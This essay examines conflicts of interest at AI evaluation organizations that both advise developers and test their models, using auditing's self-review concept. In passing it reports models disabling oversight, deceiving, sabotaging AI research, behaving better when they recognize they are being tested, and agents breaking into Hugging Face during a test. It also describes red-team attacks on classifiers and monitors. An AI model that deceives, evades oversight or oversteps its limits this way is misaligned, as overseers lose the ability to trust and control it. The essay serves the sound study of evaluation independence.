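# Separating advisory work from independent testing at AI evaluation organizations

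## Why testing your own advice is a problem

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that train and release them, called developers, often let outside organizations test a model before release. These evaluation organizations, or evaluators, include companies, charities and government institutes. Some of them also help developers build or protect the models, so they can end up testing something they helped to make. People in financial auditing have long argued about whether outsiders should trust this kind of test and whether rules should keep the two jobs apart, and people in AI have now begun to argue about the same questions.

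*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the usual testing methods: automated question sets, longer tasks in which the model uses software tools, attacks by human experts (red teaming), and studies that compare people working with and without the model's help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators typically work remotely, through a programming interface, though since March 2026 two of them have also spent days or weeks inside developers' offices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names users, policymakers, investors and insurers as the people who need the results. These people can't easily check for themselves, because many of the details are confidential and take expertise to interpret.

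Independent testing is testing that outsiders can rely on because the tester has no stake in the result. Advisory work is anything an evaluator does to help a developer build, train, protect or document a model, whether or not the developer pays. UK AISI lists both among the benefits of outside evaluation, saying that the evaluator verifies companies' claims without conflicts of interest and is also a "constructive partner" whose feedback improves the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, likewise sees outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and supplement expertise. Combining the two roles is often harmless, but it becomes a problem when evaluators have to test the results of their own judgment.

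### Three kinds of advisory work

The problem is clearest when an evaluator helps design safeguards, which are measures that limit harm from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers that flag misuse, and monitoring what it does. The evaluator may tell the developer which requests a classifier should catch, write the examples it learns from, or set how suspicious a conversation must look before the system blocks it. Any later test of the safeguard then tests the evaluator's own choices.

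Building evaluations for the developer's own use leaves the model untouched. The developer runs the evaluation in-house, say to decide whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and rests a public safety claim on the score. Trouble comes if the same evaluator later has to judge that claim. Should the evaluation turn out to be too narrow, the honest finding is that the evaluator's own product does not work. (Using your own tests on somebody else's model is a different matter. Every tester does that.)

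An evaluator may also help train the model by supplying data, or automatically scored practice tasks that the model learns from by trial and error. This help can affect many parts of the model's behavior, and nobody can tell afterwards which part came from the evaluator, so it is hard to say which tests are compromised. If the evaluator then tests for a habit it helped train, a good score may show only that the model has learned the evaluator's idea of good behavior.

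### The self-review threat

The problem these cases share is known in accounting as a self-review threat. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which writes a code of ethics for the profession, defines this as the risk that an accountant will not properly evaluate an earlier judgment or piece of work on which the present job relies (IESBA, 2025). The earlier work can be the accountant's own or that of anyone else in the same firm, so the threat applies to organizations as well as individuals.

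IESBA requires an audit firm to consider two questions before it provides another service to a client that it audits. The first is whether the results of the service might end up in, or affect, the records, controls or financial statements that the firm will audit. The second is whether the audit team might have to evaluate or rely on judgments that the firm made while providing the service. If both answers are yes, the service might create a self-review threat. For AI evaluation, the equivalent questions are whether the advice ends up in the model, safeguard or safety claim under test, and whether the testers will evaluate or rely on the adviser's decisions.

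Even a competent and honest evaluator can do badly at testing their own advice, partly because of what they don't know. Someone who didn't think of a line of attack while designing a defense probably won't think of it while testing that defense, and trying harder doesn't help much.

Pride and reputation can also bias a tester. Testers who find a flaw in their own work have to tell the client, the public and their boss that they made a mistake, which they don't have to do when the flaw is in a stranger's work. Some will do so without hesitation, but others will look again at an ambiguous result and decide that it probably isn't a flaw. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, says that organizations that evaluate themselves "may be more forgiving" than outsiders. NTIA was referring to developers that assess their own systems, but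 an evaluator that advised on a system is partly in the same position.

The effects of the designers' deliberate assumptions are the hardest to see. The designers decided who the likely attackers are, what counts as a harmful answer, and how many false alarms are tolerable. If the testers start from the same decisions, the test measures how well the design meets them, not whether they were right. IESBA lists biases that fit this pattern, including anchoring on an initial piece of information, giving more weight to evidence that confirms a belief, and overestimating one's own ability to assess a risk. This reasoning about how reviewers behave gives reason to expect an effect but doesn't show how large it is, which matters a good deal to any argument about bans.

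### Money is a separate problem

Self-review is a separate problem from economic dependence, which is the risk that a reviewer softens its findings to keep a client's money. AI evaluators do face that risk. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften findings if they depend on the developer for future work, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small and so vulnerable to relying on the companies whose products they evaluate. But neither of IESBA's two questions is about fees. An evaluator that has never advised anyone and lives on fees for testing one developer's models is economically dependent, but it isn't reviewing its own advice. A common fund that paid every evaluator would remove economic dependence but not self-review.

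Unpaid advice produces the reverse case, and Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes something close to it. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration, a US government agency, spent a year red teaming Anthropic's models. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of test prompts from the agency's examples. The agency confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, and the two organizations refined the classifier and repeated the process. In preliminary testing, it caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms.

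Anthropic calls the cooperation voluntary, mentions no payment, and does not present the agency's check as independent. But the answer to both of the accountants' questions is still yes, because the agency's indicators went into the classifier and the agency then judged results that depended on them. Real conversations were more varied than the test prompts, and the classifier flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East. A further step that reviewed flagged conversations together corrected these false alarms, and Anthropic reports that the classifier performed well overall. The episode shows that a perfect score on false alarms can reflect what the test writers happened to imagine. It does not prove that self-review was the cause, since an outsider's test prompts might have missed the news stories too.

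Unpaid evaluators can still have a motive to please developers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models, and Brundage and colleagues worry that an auditor may think continued access depends on favorable findings. Access can therefore influence an auditor much as a fee can, but the self-review threat exists even without a motive to please anyone.

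### A classifier tuned in March and tested in June

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks an evaluator in March to tune its misuse classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. The evaluator's staff list the ways people might seek help with a weapon, write example prompts for each, and label them. They then choose the threshold at which the classifier blocks a conversation, setting it a little high because the developer does not want to block chemistry students. In June the developer hires the same evaluator to test the classifier and publish the result.

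Suppose that attempts at misuse come in ten equally common kinds, and that the March list included eight of them. The classifier catches 95% of attempts of the listed kinds and 30% of the rest. The June testers write new prompts, but they have the same understanding of the threat, so they test only those eight kinds and report a catch rate of 95%. The true rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82%, so 18 in 100 attempts get through, rather than the 5 that a reader of the report would expect.

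Testing with new prompts does not solve this problem. Machine learning researchers normally keep the tasks used for tuning separate from those used for testing, and UK AISI does so in its own work. This separation can reveal that a system does well only on the examples used to tune it, but it cannot reveal a weakness to a kind of attack that is missing from both sets.

The March team, working from its own list, will miss both of the kinds of attack it forgot every time. Testers at a different organization would have gaps too, though probably not all the same ones. If they had a one-in-five chance of overlooking each kind of attack, regardless of what the March team overlooked, they would miss both of those kinds only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Testers across the field read the same papers, and some have worked in the same places, so their gaps overlap and the real figure must be higher.

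Some errors do not show up in the score. In March the staff labeled certain borderline requests harmless. In June they use the same guide and label similar requests harmless again, so when the classifier lets them through, each one counts as a correct answer even if the label is wrong. The June testers also take the threshold's trade-off as their standard, so nobody asks whether letting chemistry students through was worth the extra misses.

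Now suppose that someone testing in June finds one of the forgotten kinds of attack. To be accurate, they would have to write that a safeguard their own organization tuned three months ago fails against a whole class of attacks more often than it works. They could instead call the weakness a known limitation, outside the agreed scope, or low in severity, and any of these softer descriptions might be fair. Testers who had no part in the March project would have less reason to be embarrassed, but they might still inherit its threat list and labeling guide, both of which carry their employer's name.

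### Where feedback turns into advice

Telling a developer what went wrong is much of the point of testing, so not every exchange with a developer should count as advisory work. Reporting a flaw is feedback, even when it leads to large changes in the product. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes government testers from the two countries attacking successive versions of the company's classifiers and reporting ways past them, while the company's own engineers made the changes. One finding led Anthropic to restructure the safeguard instead of fixing a single vulnerability, but by this account the company did the redesign itself.

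Suggesting a fix is harder to classify. When the public has a strong interest in a client, IESBA forbids the audit firm to provide services that might create a self-review threat, but makes an exception for advice on matters that arise during the audit. The auditor may recommend better controls or propose corrections to the accounts, as long as the firm does not take over management's responsibilities. The firm must deal with any other threats the advice creates, but the self-review threat may remain. IESBA presumably tolerates it because an auditor who could point out an error but never discuss how to fix it would be of little use.

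The same distinction would work for AI. "Your classifier misses disguised requests, so cover them" is a recommendation that comes out of a test, while writing the new training examples and choosing the new threshold is design. Many cases in between are unclear. Anthropic mentions daily contact with the government testers during critical phases, and credits them with useful views on evidence requirements, monitoring and rapid response. With contact that frequent, it would be hard to identify the message at which feedback became advice.

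Retesting a fix is ordinary testing if the developer designed the fix. Charnock and colleagues say one advantage of a continuous presence is that evaluators can follow fixes through and check that they keep working. If the evaluator designed the fix, the retest has the same problem as the March and June case, with a shorter gap. Whoever designed the fix, a useful retest needs new variants of the attack. Replaying the old one is weak evidence, since it may show only that the developer has blocked that specific attack.

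Selling a test set that the developer then trains against is advisory work, whatever the contract calls it. The model's score on that set is then no longer very informative, and a new set by the same authors will tend to share their assumptions. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the evaluator's explicit consent. Consent settles who is at fault, but it doesn't make the score any more informative. The biosecurity evaluator SecureBio goes further and bars firms from training on any part of its evaluations. It withholds some tasks from everyone outside the organization, keeps the solutions to its other private tasks from the firms, and reports only summary results, so that a developer cannot work out which questions to train on. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money for other assessments, and discloses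 which are which. That disclosure addresses concerns about payment, but keeping developers from training on the test depends on secrecy.

### Independence of mind and in appearance

IESBA defines two kinds of independence. Independence of mind means reaching a conclusion without being affected by influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that a reviewer's integrity, objectivity or skepticism had been compromised. The third party need not be an accountant, but must know the relevant facts and be able to weigh them impartially.

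The June testers may well have had independence of mind in the everyday sense of wanting the truth and fearing nobody, but that would not have put the two missing kinds of attack on their list. They plainly lacked independence in appearance, which is the part that people relying on the result can check. An insurer cannot inspect a tester's state of mind, but it can find out who tuned the classifier in March if somebody discloses it. NTIA treats independence as crucial to public trust in evaluation results. An insurer that learns of the March contract only after relying on the June report has good reason to discount the result, however fair the test was.

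## AI evaluators that also advise, build or sell safeguards

Several organizations that test frontier models also do other work for the models' developers. Only some of this work is paid, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it affects what the organization later tests.

### Helping to train a model, then testing it

Apollo Research, which has offices in London and San Francisco, tests models for scheming, which means pursuing their own goals while appearing to do what people want. In December 2024, for example, Apollo gave OpenAI's o1 tasks with conflicting goals and checked whether the model would disable oversight, copy itself elsewhere or manipulate data, and whether it would deny this afterwards. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 entries of this kind from August 2024 to July 2026. Twelve concern OpenAI's models, three Anthropic's and one Meta's. Apollo declined to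 give a formal assessment of one of the Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6. The results appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish about how a new model was tested.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint study in which OpenAI and the evaluator went beyond testing and tried to train scheming out of versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. They taught the models to read a short set of rules before acting and to reason about how the rules applied. The rules forbid covert action and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and to refuse a task if it cannot comply. The researchers then measured how often the models took covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task.

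OpenAI appears to have been the main designer of the training. It led most of the work on the models, and the rules follow the pattern of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Apollo led the evaluations and the analysis, but it also built training environments, the simulated tasks in which the models practiced. Both teams had the training data and the test data. Apollo therefore tested training that it had helped to build, and the answer to both of IESBA's questions is yes. The work was joint research and neither organization hid this overlap. OpenAI set out the division of labor in a closing note.

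The study did include one protection. According to OpenAI, different researchers built the test environments (more than 180 across 26 evaluations) independently of the training environments, using other methods and targeting other uses of the models. This makes it unlikely that the models had merely learned the practice tasks. It protects less against shared assumptions, because OpenAI does not say whether the two groups of researchers came from different organizations, and IESBA counts work by anyone in the same firm.

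On these tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction. OpenAI also ran an internal test on conversations representative of real use, in which a model might claim to have improved a user's code when it had not. The training reduced deception on that test by just over half, from 31.4% to 14.2%.

The difference between the two reductions does not show that self-review biased Apollo's results. OpenAI warns that it measured the two kinds of behavior by different methods, so the reductions are not directly comparable. OpenAI also ran the test with the less favorable result, although it had led the training and had at least as much reason as Apollo to want a good one.

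It still matters who judges whether a model schemes. OpenAI points out that training against scheming may remove it or may teach the model to hide it better, and that both outcomes look the same from outside. The researchers found that the trained models more often recognized that they were being tested. When the researchers removed thoughts about testing from a model's written reasoning, it schemed more, and when they added such thoughts, it schemed less. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests. Estimating how much takes judgment, and a tester who worked on the training has a reason to prefer the interpretation that makes it look more effective. In this case, the two partners also published the less favorable interpretation.

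After the study, OpenAI renewed the partnership and put the scheming evaluations into a pilot program in which developers test each other's models, so developers could use Apollo's tests themselves. Apollo has since assessed six more OpenAI releases for scheming. If OpenAI trained any of those models in the environments that Apollo built, Apollo was reviewing its own work in a released product. In its account, OpenAI describes training experimental versions of two models this way but does not say whether later models received the same training.

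Apollo Research's findings since then are weak evidence that it tests OpenAI's models independently. In February 2026 it reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, with near-perfect scores that beat the human baselines. In July it found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. The evidence is weak because nobody knows what a tester without ties to OpenAI would have found. Apollo also mostly compares OpenAI's models with their predecessors, which would not reveal a weakness that the same training had left in all of them.

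### Building a monitor while testing other monitors

In January 2026 Apollo changed from a nonprofit project into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally committed to a public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said the main reason was that demand for its research and evaluations was growing faster than a nonprofit could meet it. The company raised money from investors, led by the venture capital firm 50Y, to build products. None of the investors it named is a frontier developer. Philanthropy still pays for part of its governance work and research.

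Apollo Research's product, Watcher, monitors coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. According to Apollo's *Watcher is now self-serve*, it scores each action an agent takes and blocks dangerous ones, such as leaking a password or deleting infrastructure, before they happen. It works with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so it supervises agents from two developers whose models Apollo tests. Individuals can use it for free, and Apollo invites companies to contact it about hosting Watcher themselves. By December 2026, Watcher was processing trillions of tokens (small chunks of text) a month at fast-growing companies that build agents and at multinationals, according to Apollo's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*.

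Apollo also tests developers' own monitors. One of these, Anthropic's auto mode, decides whether to allow or block a Claude Code agent's next action. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* reports that Apollo attacked auto mode in a pilot with Anthropic, published in July 2026, and then attacked a similar OpenAI system, Codex auto-review, in September. Apollo is now working with OpenAI to deal with the weaknesses it found.

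That last step is advisory work if Apollo designs the fixes, but not if it only explains its attacks. Apollo has described the cooperation in only one general sentence, which could describe either. Apollo also intends to move from external attacks on monitors to embedded evaluations, in which testers work inside the developer.

Besides self-review and economic dependence, the pilots raise the problem of competition, since Apollo was testing products that do much the same job as its own product, Watcher. Unlike the wish to keep a client, a rival product gives an evaluator a reason to be harsh, because every weakness in a built-in monitor is an argument for installing another one. Apollo makes that argument in general terms when it advertises Watcher, claiming that existing guardrails "don't suffice." This doesn't mean that Apollo exaggerated anything. The two developers agreed to the pilots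 and could check the attacks themselves. A customer choosing between monitors can't easily do that, and should know that the tester also makes one.

Apollo Research separates its evaluations from its products by assigning them to different teams. When it became a company, it promised to build a separate product arm while continuing to expand its research. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a monitoring team with a research subteam and a product subteam that "feed into each other". The researchers develop monitors, the product staff turn them into tools for customers, and experience with customers informs further research. Apollo also publishes its findings to help AI companies improve their own monitors. This is probably a good way to make monitors, but it deliberately links research to product work, at least within that team, where a firewall would keep them apart.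 The scheming researchers, who run the evaluations, work in another team, but both teams answer to the same chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists him under leadership and also under monitoring and product.

Once Apollo's board has grown to six members, two seats will go to "mission directors," who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the company's mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress. A mission director could object if sales began to affect the evaluations. But their role is to protect the company's mission of reducing extreme risks, and a director who cares only about that mission might still be happy for Apollo to test a safeguard it designed.

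### What Apollo's conflict rules cover

Apollo Research published *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) two months before it became a company. The norms begin with the principle that evaluators deserve fair pay, and Apollo generally asks clients to pay market rates. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome, as well as miscellaneous grants and investments from organizations it tests or expects to test. Staff with a financial interest in a developer must stay out of that developer's evaluation, and Apollo will not accept work that would misrepresent its research.

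These rules about money are sensible, because a success fee would be about the worst way to pay a tester, and an investment from a developer would give that developer influence that outlasts any one contract. But none of the published rules covers earlier advice. A researcher who built training environments for OpenAI but owned no OpenAI shares could evaluate the resulting model without breaking the rules. The rules also don't clearly cover product sales. If a developer bought Watcher for its own engineers, the payment would be neither a grant nor an investment, and Apollo could still test that developer's models.

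Such a sale is plausible. Apollo Research said in January 2026 that it would first offer its products to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents. That description would include the large developers, although Apollo has not named one as a customer. Apollo has published only some details of its internal policy, so it may have stricter rules that it has not made public. Those rules might support independence of mind, but they would do little for independence in appearance because outsiders can't see them.

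Apollo has another minor problem with appearances. Its home page carries praise from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and from OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who is glad that OpenAI works with Apollo. Praise from clients is normal in most kinds of business, but it would seem odd for an audit firm to advertise with praise from the companies it audits.

### Security companies and data sellers

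Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a security company that runs simulated cyberattacks with frontier models. It tests how much a model could help an attacker and how well the model resists attack. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* notes that OpenAI cites its evaluations in the system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, and that researchers at Google DeepMind have used its testing platform. Irregular also works with the British government to vet the cyber abilities of frontier models.

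Irregular also designs defenses. It wrote a paper with Anthropic on confidential inference, a way of running a model so that people with access to the computers cannot read the data or copy the model. It also wrote with the research organization RAND about preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Irregular had raised $80 million, in funding led by the investment firms Sequoia and Redpoint, and already had millions in yearly revenue. It presents testing and defense as parts of a single business, and the introduction contains no policy on conflicts between them.

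How serious this is depends on what Irregular tests. Suppose it helps a developer protect its model weights and then measures whether the model can find security flaws in other people's software. The defense doesn't affect the score, and the testers don't rely on the designers' judgment, so there is little or no self-review. If the developer instead asks Irregular whether the weights it helped protect are safe from theft, Irregular would be testing its own design. A rule based only on whether an evaluator both tests and advises the same client would treat these two cases alike. But economic dependence could be the same in both, since the developer is a customer Irregular would presumably like to keep.

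An evaluator can also have a conflict of interest if it sells training data, as Scale AI does. Scale agreed with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) to jointly develop new evaluations and to use them to test developers' models. The tests could cover math, reasoning and coding, among other subjects. A developer could choose to have its model tested once and share the results with government institutes in several countries. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build costly testing facilities of their own. It described the companies doing this testing as "independent entities."

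Scale also sells training data to developers. In 2025, after Scale had announced the agreement, Meta, itself a developer, bought a large minority stake in the company. These are separate conflicts of interest. If Scale supplied the math examples used to train a model and then tested that model's math, it would be reviewing its own work. Meta's stake would be a problem even if Scale sold no data, because Scale would be grading the models of a major shareholder and its competitors.

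The government's role in designing the tests offers some protection, because Scale AI would not decide alone what to measure. But developers take part voluntarily and decide whether the institute sees their results, and Scale lists better performance before release among the benefits of testing. A developer could therefore use the service as a practice exam and never show outsiders the results.

### Testers that do not charge developers

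METR, an American nonprofit, takes no money from AI companies. It measures what AI agents can do and assesses whether developers are on course to lose control of them. METR relies on donations and cannot accept those made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help with assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR's *Featured Research* states that the organization accepts no compensation for its risk assessments.

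This policy has a financial cost. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained the models and built the protections. METR therefore has to hire people who might otherwise work for the developers, and use donors' money to compete with the developers' salaries.

METR also has ties to developers, which give it access to models and a significant amount of free use for evaluations, research and engineering. It discloses this support and promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to report the rest in its assessments of companies. Reporting them there protects readers more directly than a general policy does, because anyone deciding whether to trust an assessment finds the conflict in the same document.

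METR has also given some influential advice. It prototyped the idea that developers should plan safeguards according to a model's measured capabilities, so that models with more dangerous abilities get stronger protection. Many developers have since adopted safety policies built on this idea. METR now reviews developers' arguments about risk. In October 2025 it published reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage and of OpenAI's method for testing the dangers of gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download.

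When METR reviews Anthropic's risk report, it can find that the evidence about sabotage is weak without admitting any mistake of its own. Finding fault with the general approach behind Anthropic's policy would be harder, because METR helped to spread it. METR would face this difficulty if, for example, capability tests were a poor guide to when a model needs stronger safeguards. A ban on paid advice would not affect this case, because no fee is involved.

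The gpt-oss review is closer to the advice an auditor is permitted to give. METR made recommendations on OpenAI's experiments and published a summary of them and of what OpenAI did in response. Readers of any later METR assessment of those experiments can therefore see which parts METR influenced. Apollo says only in general terms that it helped OpenAI with its monitor, so readers can't tell which parts Apollo influenced.

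A tester can depend on AI companies' goodwill even when they pay it no fees, as METR's largest joint assessment so far shows. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine unpublished evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's summary, the companies could decide what unpublished evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report.

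Companies that control the evidence can still shape what readers learn, since an assessor may have to state a conclusion without its best support. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It stands by its conclusions but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. One commenter on the report pointed to a footnote about companies' freedom to leave the process silently and argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. That is a fair description of a voluntary system, but it also applies to evaluators that never give advice, so separating advice from testing would not fix this imbalance.

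METR also investigates accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation, and METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behavior in August. The break-in was a serious failure to keep a test away from real companies, but it is not evidence that an evaluator slanted its findings. It would be a mistake to use it as an argument about conflicts of interest, because a tester that has no clients and has never given advice can also set up a test badly.

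The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is publicly funded, so it faces less commercial pressure than any company. It tests models and safeguards, and it also helps developers improve the safeguards, as it did with Anthropic's classifiers. The institute favors testing a model repeatedly throughout its life: when a model in training overtakes the previous best, after important updates, and when outside developments give people new ways to use it. Frequent testing has advantages, but it also means that the institute will more often retest safeguards that already include its own suggestions, a problem that public funding does not solve.

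Government bodies and private evaluators are also less separate than their legal forms suggest. UK AISI funds and partners with METR, and Irregular helps the British government vet models. If UK AISI wanted a second opinion on a safeguard it had helped improve, it might have trouble finding testers with no ties to it.

### Writing standards instead of testing

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, mostly avoids combining testing with advisory or safeguard work because it doesn't test models as a business. Its co-founder Brundage calls it a think tank in *The Launch of AVERI* and says it aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. It studies how such audits should work, develops tools for them and promotes policies that would increase demand for them. Some of its staff helped write AEF-1, the first standard from an association of evaluators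 that AVERI co-founded.

Brundage says that AVERI is not trying to be the auditor "exactly," which leaves room for the pilot audits it plans with companies. In a pilot, AVERI would be judging a developer's claims, not its own work. But a pilot also tests the audit method, and AVERI has long argued that audits of this kind can succeed. That makes it less suited to declaring the first pilot a success, even though it would be better placed than anyone to run it.

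AVERI's funding comes from foundations, companies and individuals, and no donor provides a majority. Unlike METR, it accepts donations from current non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, as well as from former employees. Five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have offered it free use of their models. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, disclosed all this when he launched the institute. These ties are modest for a think tank, but they would matter more if the pilots grew into regular audits of the same companies.

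The table sets out the six organizations' work, funding and published protections.

| Organization | Testing | Advisory and related work | Who pays | Stated protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Scheming; developers' monitors for coding agents | Built training environments for OpenAI; helps OpenAI deal with weaknesses in a monitor; makes Watcher | Developers at market rates, investors, philanthropy | No pay that depends on results; no separate grants or investments from organizations it tests; recusal of staff with a financial interest |
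| Irregular | Cyber abilities of models; resistance to attack | Designs defenses, including work with Anthropic | Customers and investors | None in its public introduction |
| Scale AI | Subjects such as math, reasoning and coding | Sells training data | Customers and investors, including Meta | Develops tests jointly with the US institute |
| METR | Capabilities of agents; developers' risk reports; incidents | Prototyped the idea behind developers' safety policies; recommends changes to their test methods | Donors and a European AI Office contract; developers give free use of models | No payment from AI companies; discloses remaining conflicts in its assessments |
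| AI Security Institute | Models and safeguards | Feedback that helps developers improve safeguards | British government | Keeps tasks for tuning separate from tasks for testing |
| AVERI | Pilot audits planned | Helps write audit standards; builds audit tools | Donors, including some employees of developers; developers have offered free use of models | No donor provides a majority; publishes its list of funders |

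## The case for banning the combination

None of the published protections described so far would stop an evaluator from testing something it helped to make. The argument for a rule that would do so comes mostly from people who study auditors:

1. People judge their own work too kindly.
2. They mostly do this without knowing it, so honesty and training do not remove the bias.
3. Outsiders cannot tell from a finished report whether the bias affected it.
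4. The rule should therefore keep people out of the double role, because it cannot rely on them to behave well in it.

Few people would deny the first premise as a general tendency. The argument depends mainly on the second, because if bias were a choice, honest staff and heavy penalties might be enough to prevent it.

### Experiments on unconscious bias

The claim that auditors' bias is unconscious predates the scandals that made it famous. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, 1997) began with Phar-Mor, an American discount drugstore chain whose auditors missed inflated inventory in one of the country's largest business frauds. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) later gave the name "moral seduction" to the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their knowledge.

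*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment with 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four, the world's largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five problems that accounting rules did not clearly settle, such as whether a retailer could count lifetime membership fees as income immediately. The researchers told half the auditors that the company in the problem had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor.

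Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. If the role made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in about 4% of such experiments. Age and years of experience had no effect. When the auditors gave their own figures, those working for the company again favored it, but that difference was not statistically significant.

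These auditors had reason to be careful. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias," and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after auditing Enron.

Two further experiments come closer to self-review. Each used 112 paid volunteers in groups of four, with two people playing the buyer and seller of a company and two playing their advisers. The advisers first commented on their own client's valuation. They then gave a valuation that only the researchers saw, with a bonus for coming close to the $14 million valuation given by eight professors of accounting and finance.

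In the first of these experiments, sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, although they could earn more by ignoring which side they had advised. When asked how much their role had shifted these figures, sellers' advisers guessed that it had raised theirs by about $0.9 million, and buyers' advisers that it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. The advisers knew they might be biased, but they badly underestimated the size of the bias.

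Pay made no significant difference to the private valuations. Advisers on a fixed fee were biased too, as were advisers in the other experiment who never met their clients. This suggests that changing how evaluators earn their fees would not be enough. But each combination of role and pay had only about nine advisers, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect of pay.

None of the experiments had auditors review their own advice. The professional auditors gave no advice, and they differed only in who had hired them. Taken at face value, the gap of eight percentage points is an argument against letting companies hire their own auditors, which a ban on advisory work would still allow. The gap also doesn't show which group was right, since the investor's auditors may have been too strict.

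The volunteers took a position in public and then judged the same question in private, which is more like an evaluator retesting its own design. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers may simply have wanted to be consistent with their public statements. But a wish to stay consistent with earlier advice is a large part of the worry about self-review.

The artificial setting is a bigger weakness. The volunteers had no professional reputation to protect, and nobody could punish them for fraud. The bonus for an accurate valuation was $3, or $6 if they bet on a closer one. The experiments make it plausible that honest people fail to correct for a bias they are partly aware of, but they can't show how much of that bias would remain under the checks in a real audit, or in a test of a classifier, where part of the result is a count.

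### What outsiders cannot see

The third premise follows partly from the second. In the last experiment, 57% of advisers bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were that close. If advisers can't tell when their own judgment is off, a reader of their report is unlikely to be able to tell either. A report of no serious weakness looks the same whether the safeguard is strong or the testers overlooked something.

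Disclosing the conflict to readers may not help much. In a 2002 article that James R. Martin summarizes, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that investors cannot work out how far to discount a report from an auditor with a conflict of interest. They also argued that disclosing the conflict might even make the auditor more biased.

Even if all three premises are true, they justify a ban only if milder measures, such as assigning the testing to different staff, would not work well enough. The experiments studied individuals, so they provide little evidence on whether a bias spreads from one team to another in the same organization.

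### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Supporters of a ban usually cite Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. William Powers, who led an investigation for Enron's board, reported that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco partnerships, which Enron used to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Andersen's auditors then had to decide whether the accounts treated these partnerships correctly.

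In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents about Enron. The firm stopped auditing public companies and never recovered, even though the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

Andersen did review its own advice, but this doesn't show that self-review caused the bad audits. Enron paid it $52 million a year, so it could have been lenient simply to keep the client. A ban on advisory work would have removed $27 million of that and left the $25 million in audit fees. One failure also can't show how often audit firms did both kinds of work without trouble.

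### How the existing bans work

Congress responded within weeks of the verdict with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the usual name for U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–204* (2002). Section 201 makes it unlawful for a firm that audits a public company to sell that company any of eight kinds of service during the audit:

- bookkeeping
- designing or installing financial information systems
- appraisals and valuations
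- actuarial work
- outsourced internal audit
- management or human resources functions
- broking, investment advice and investment banking
- legal and expert services unrelated to the audit

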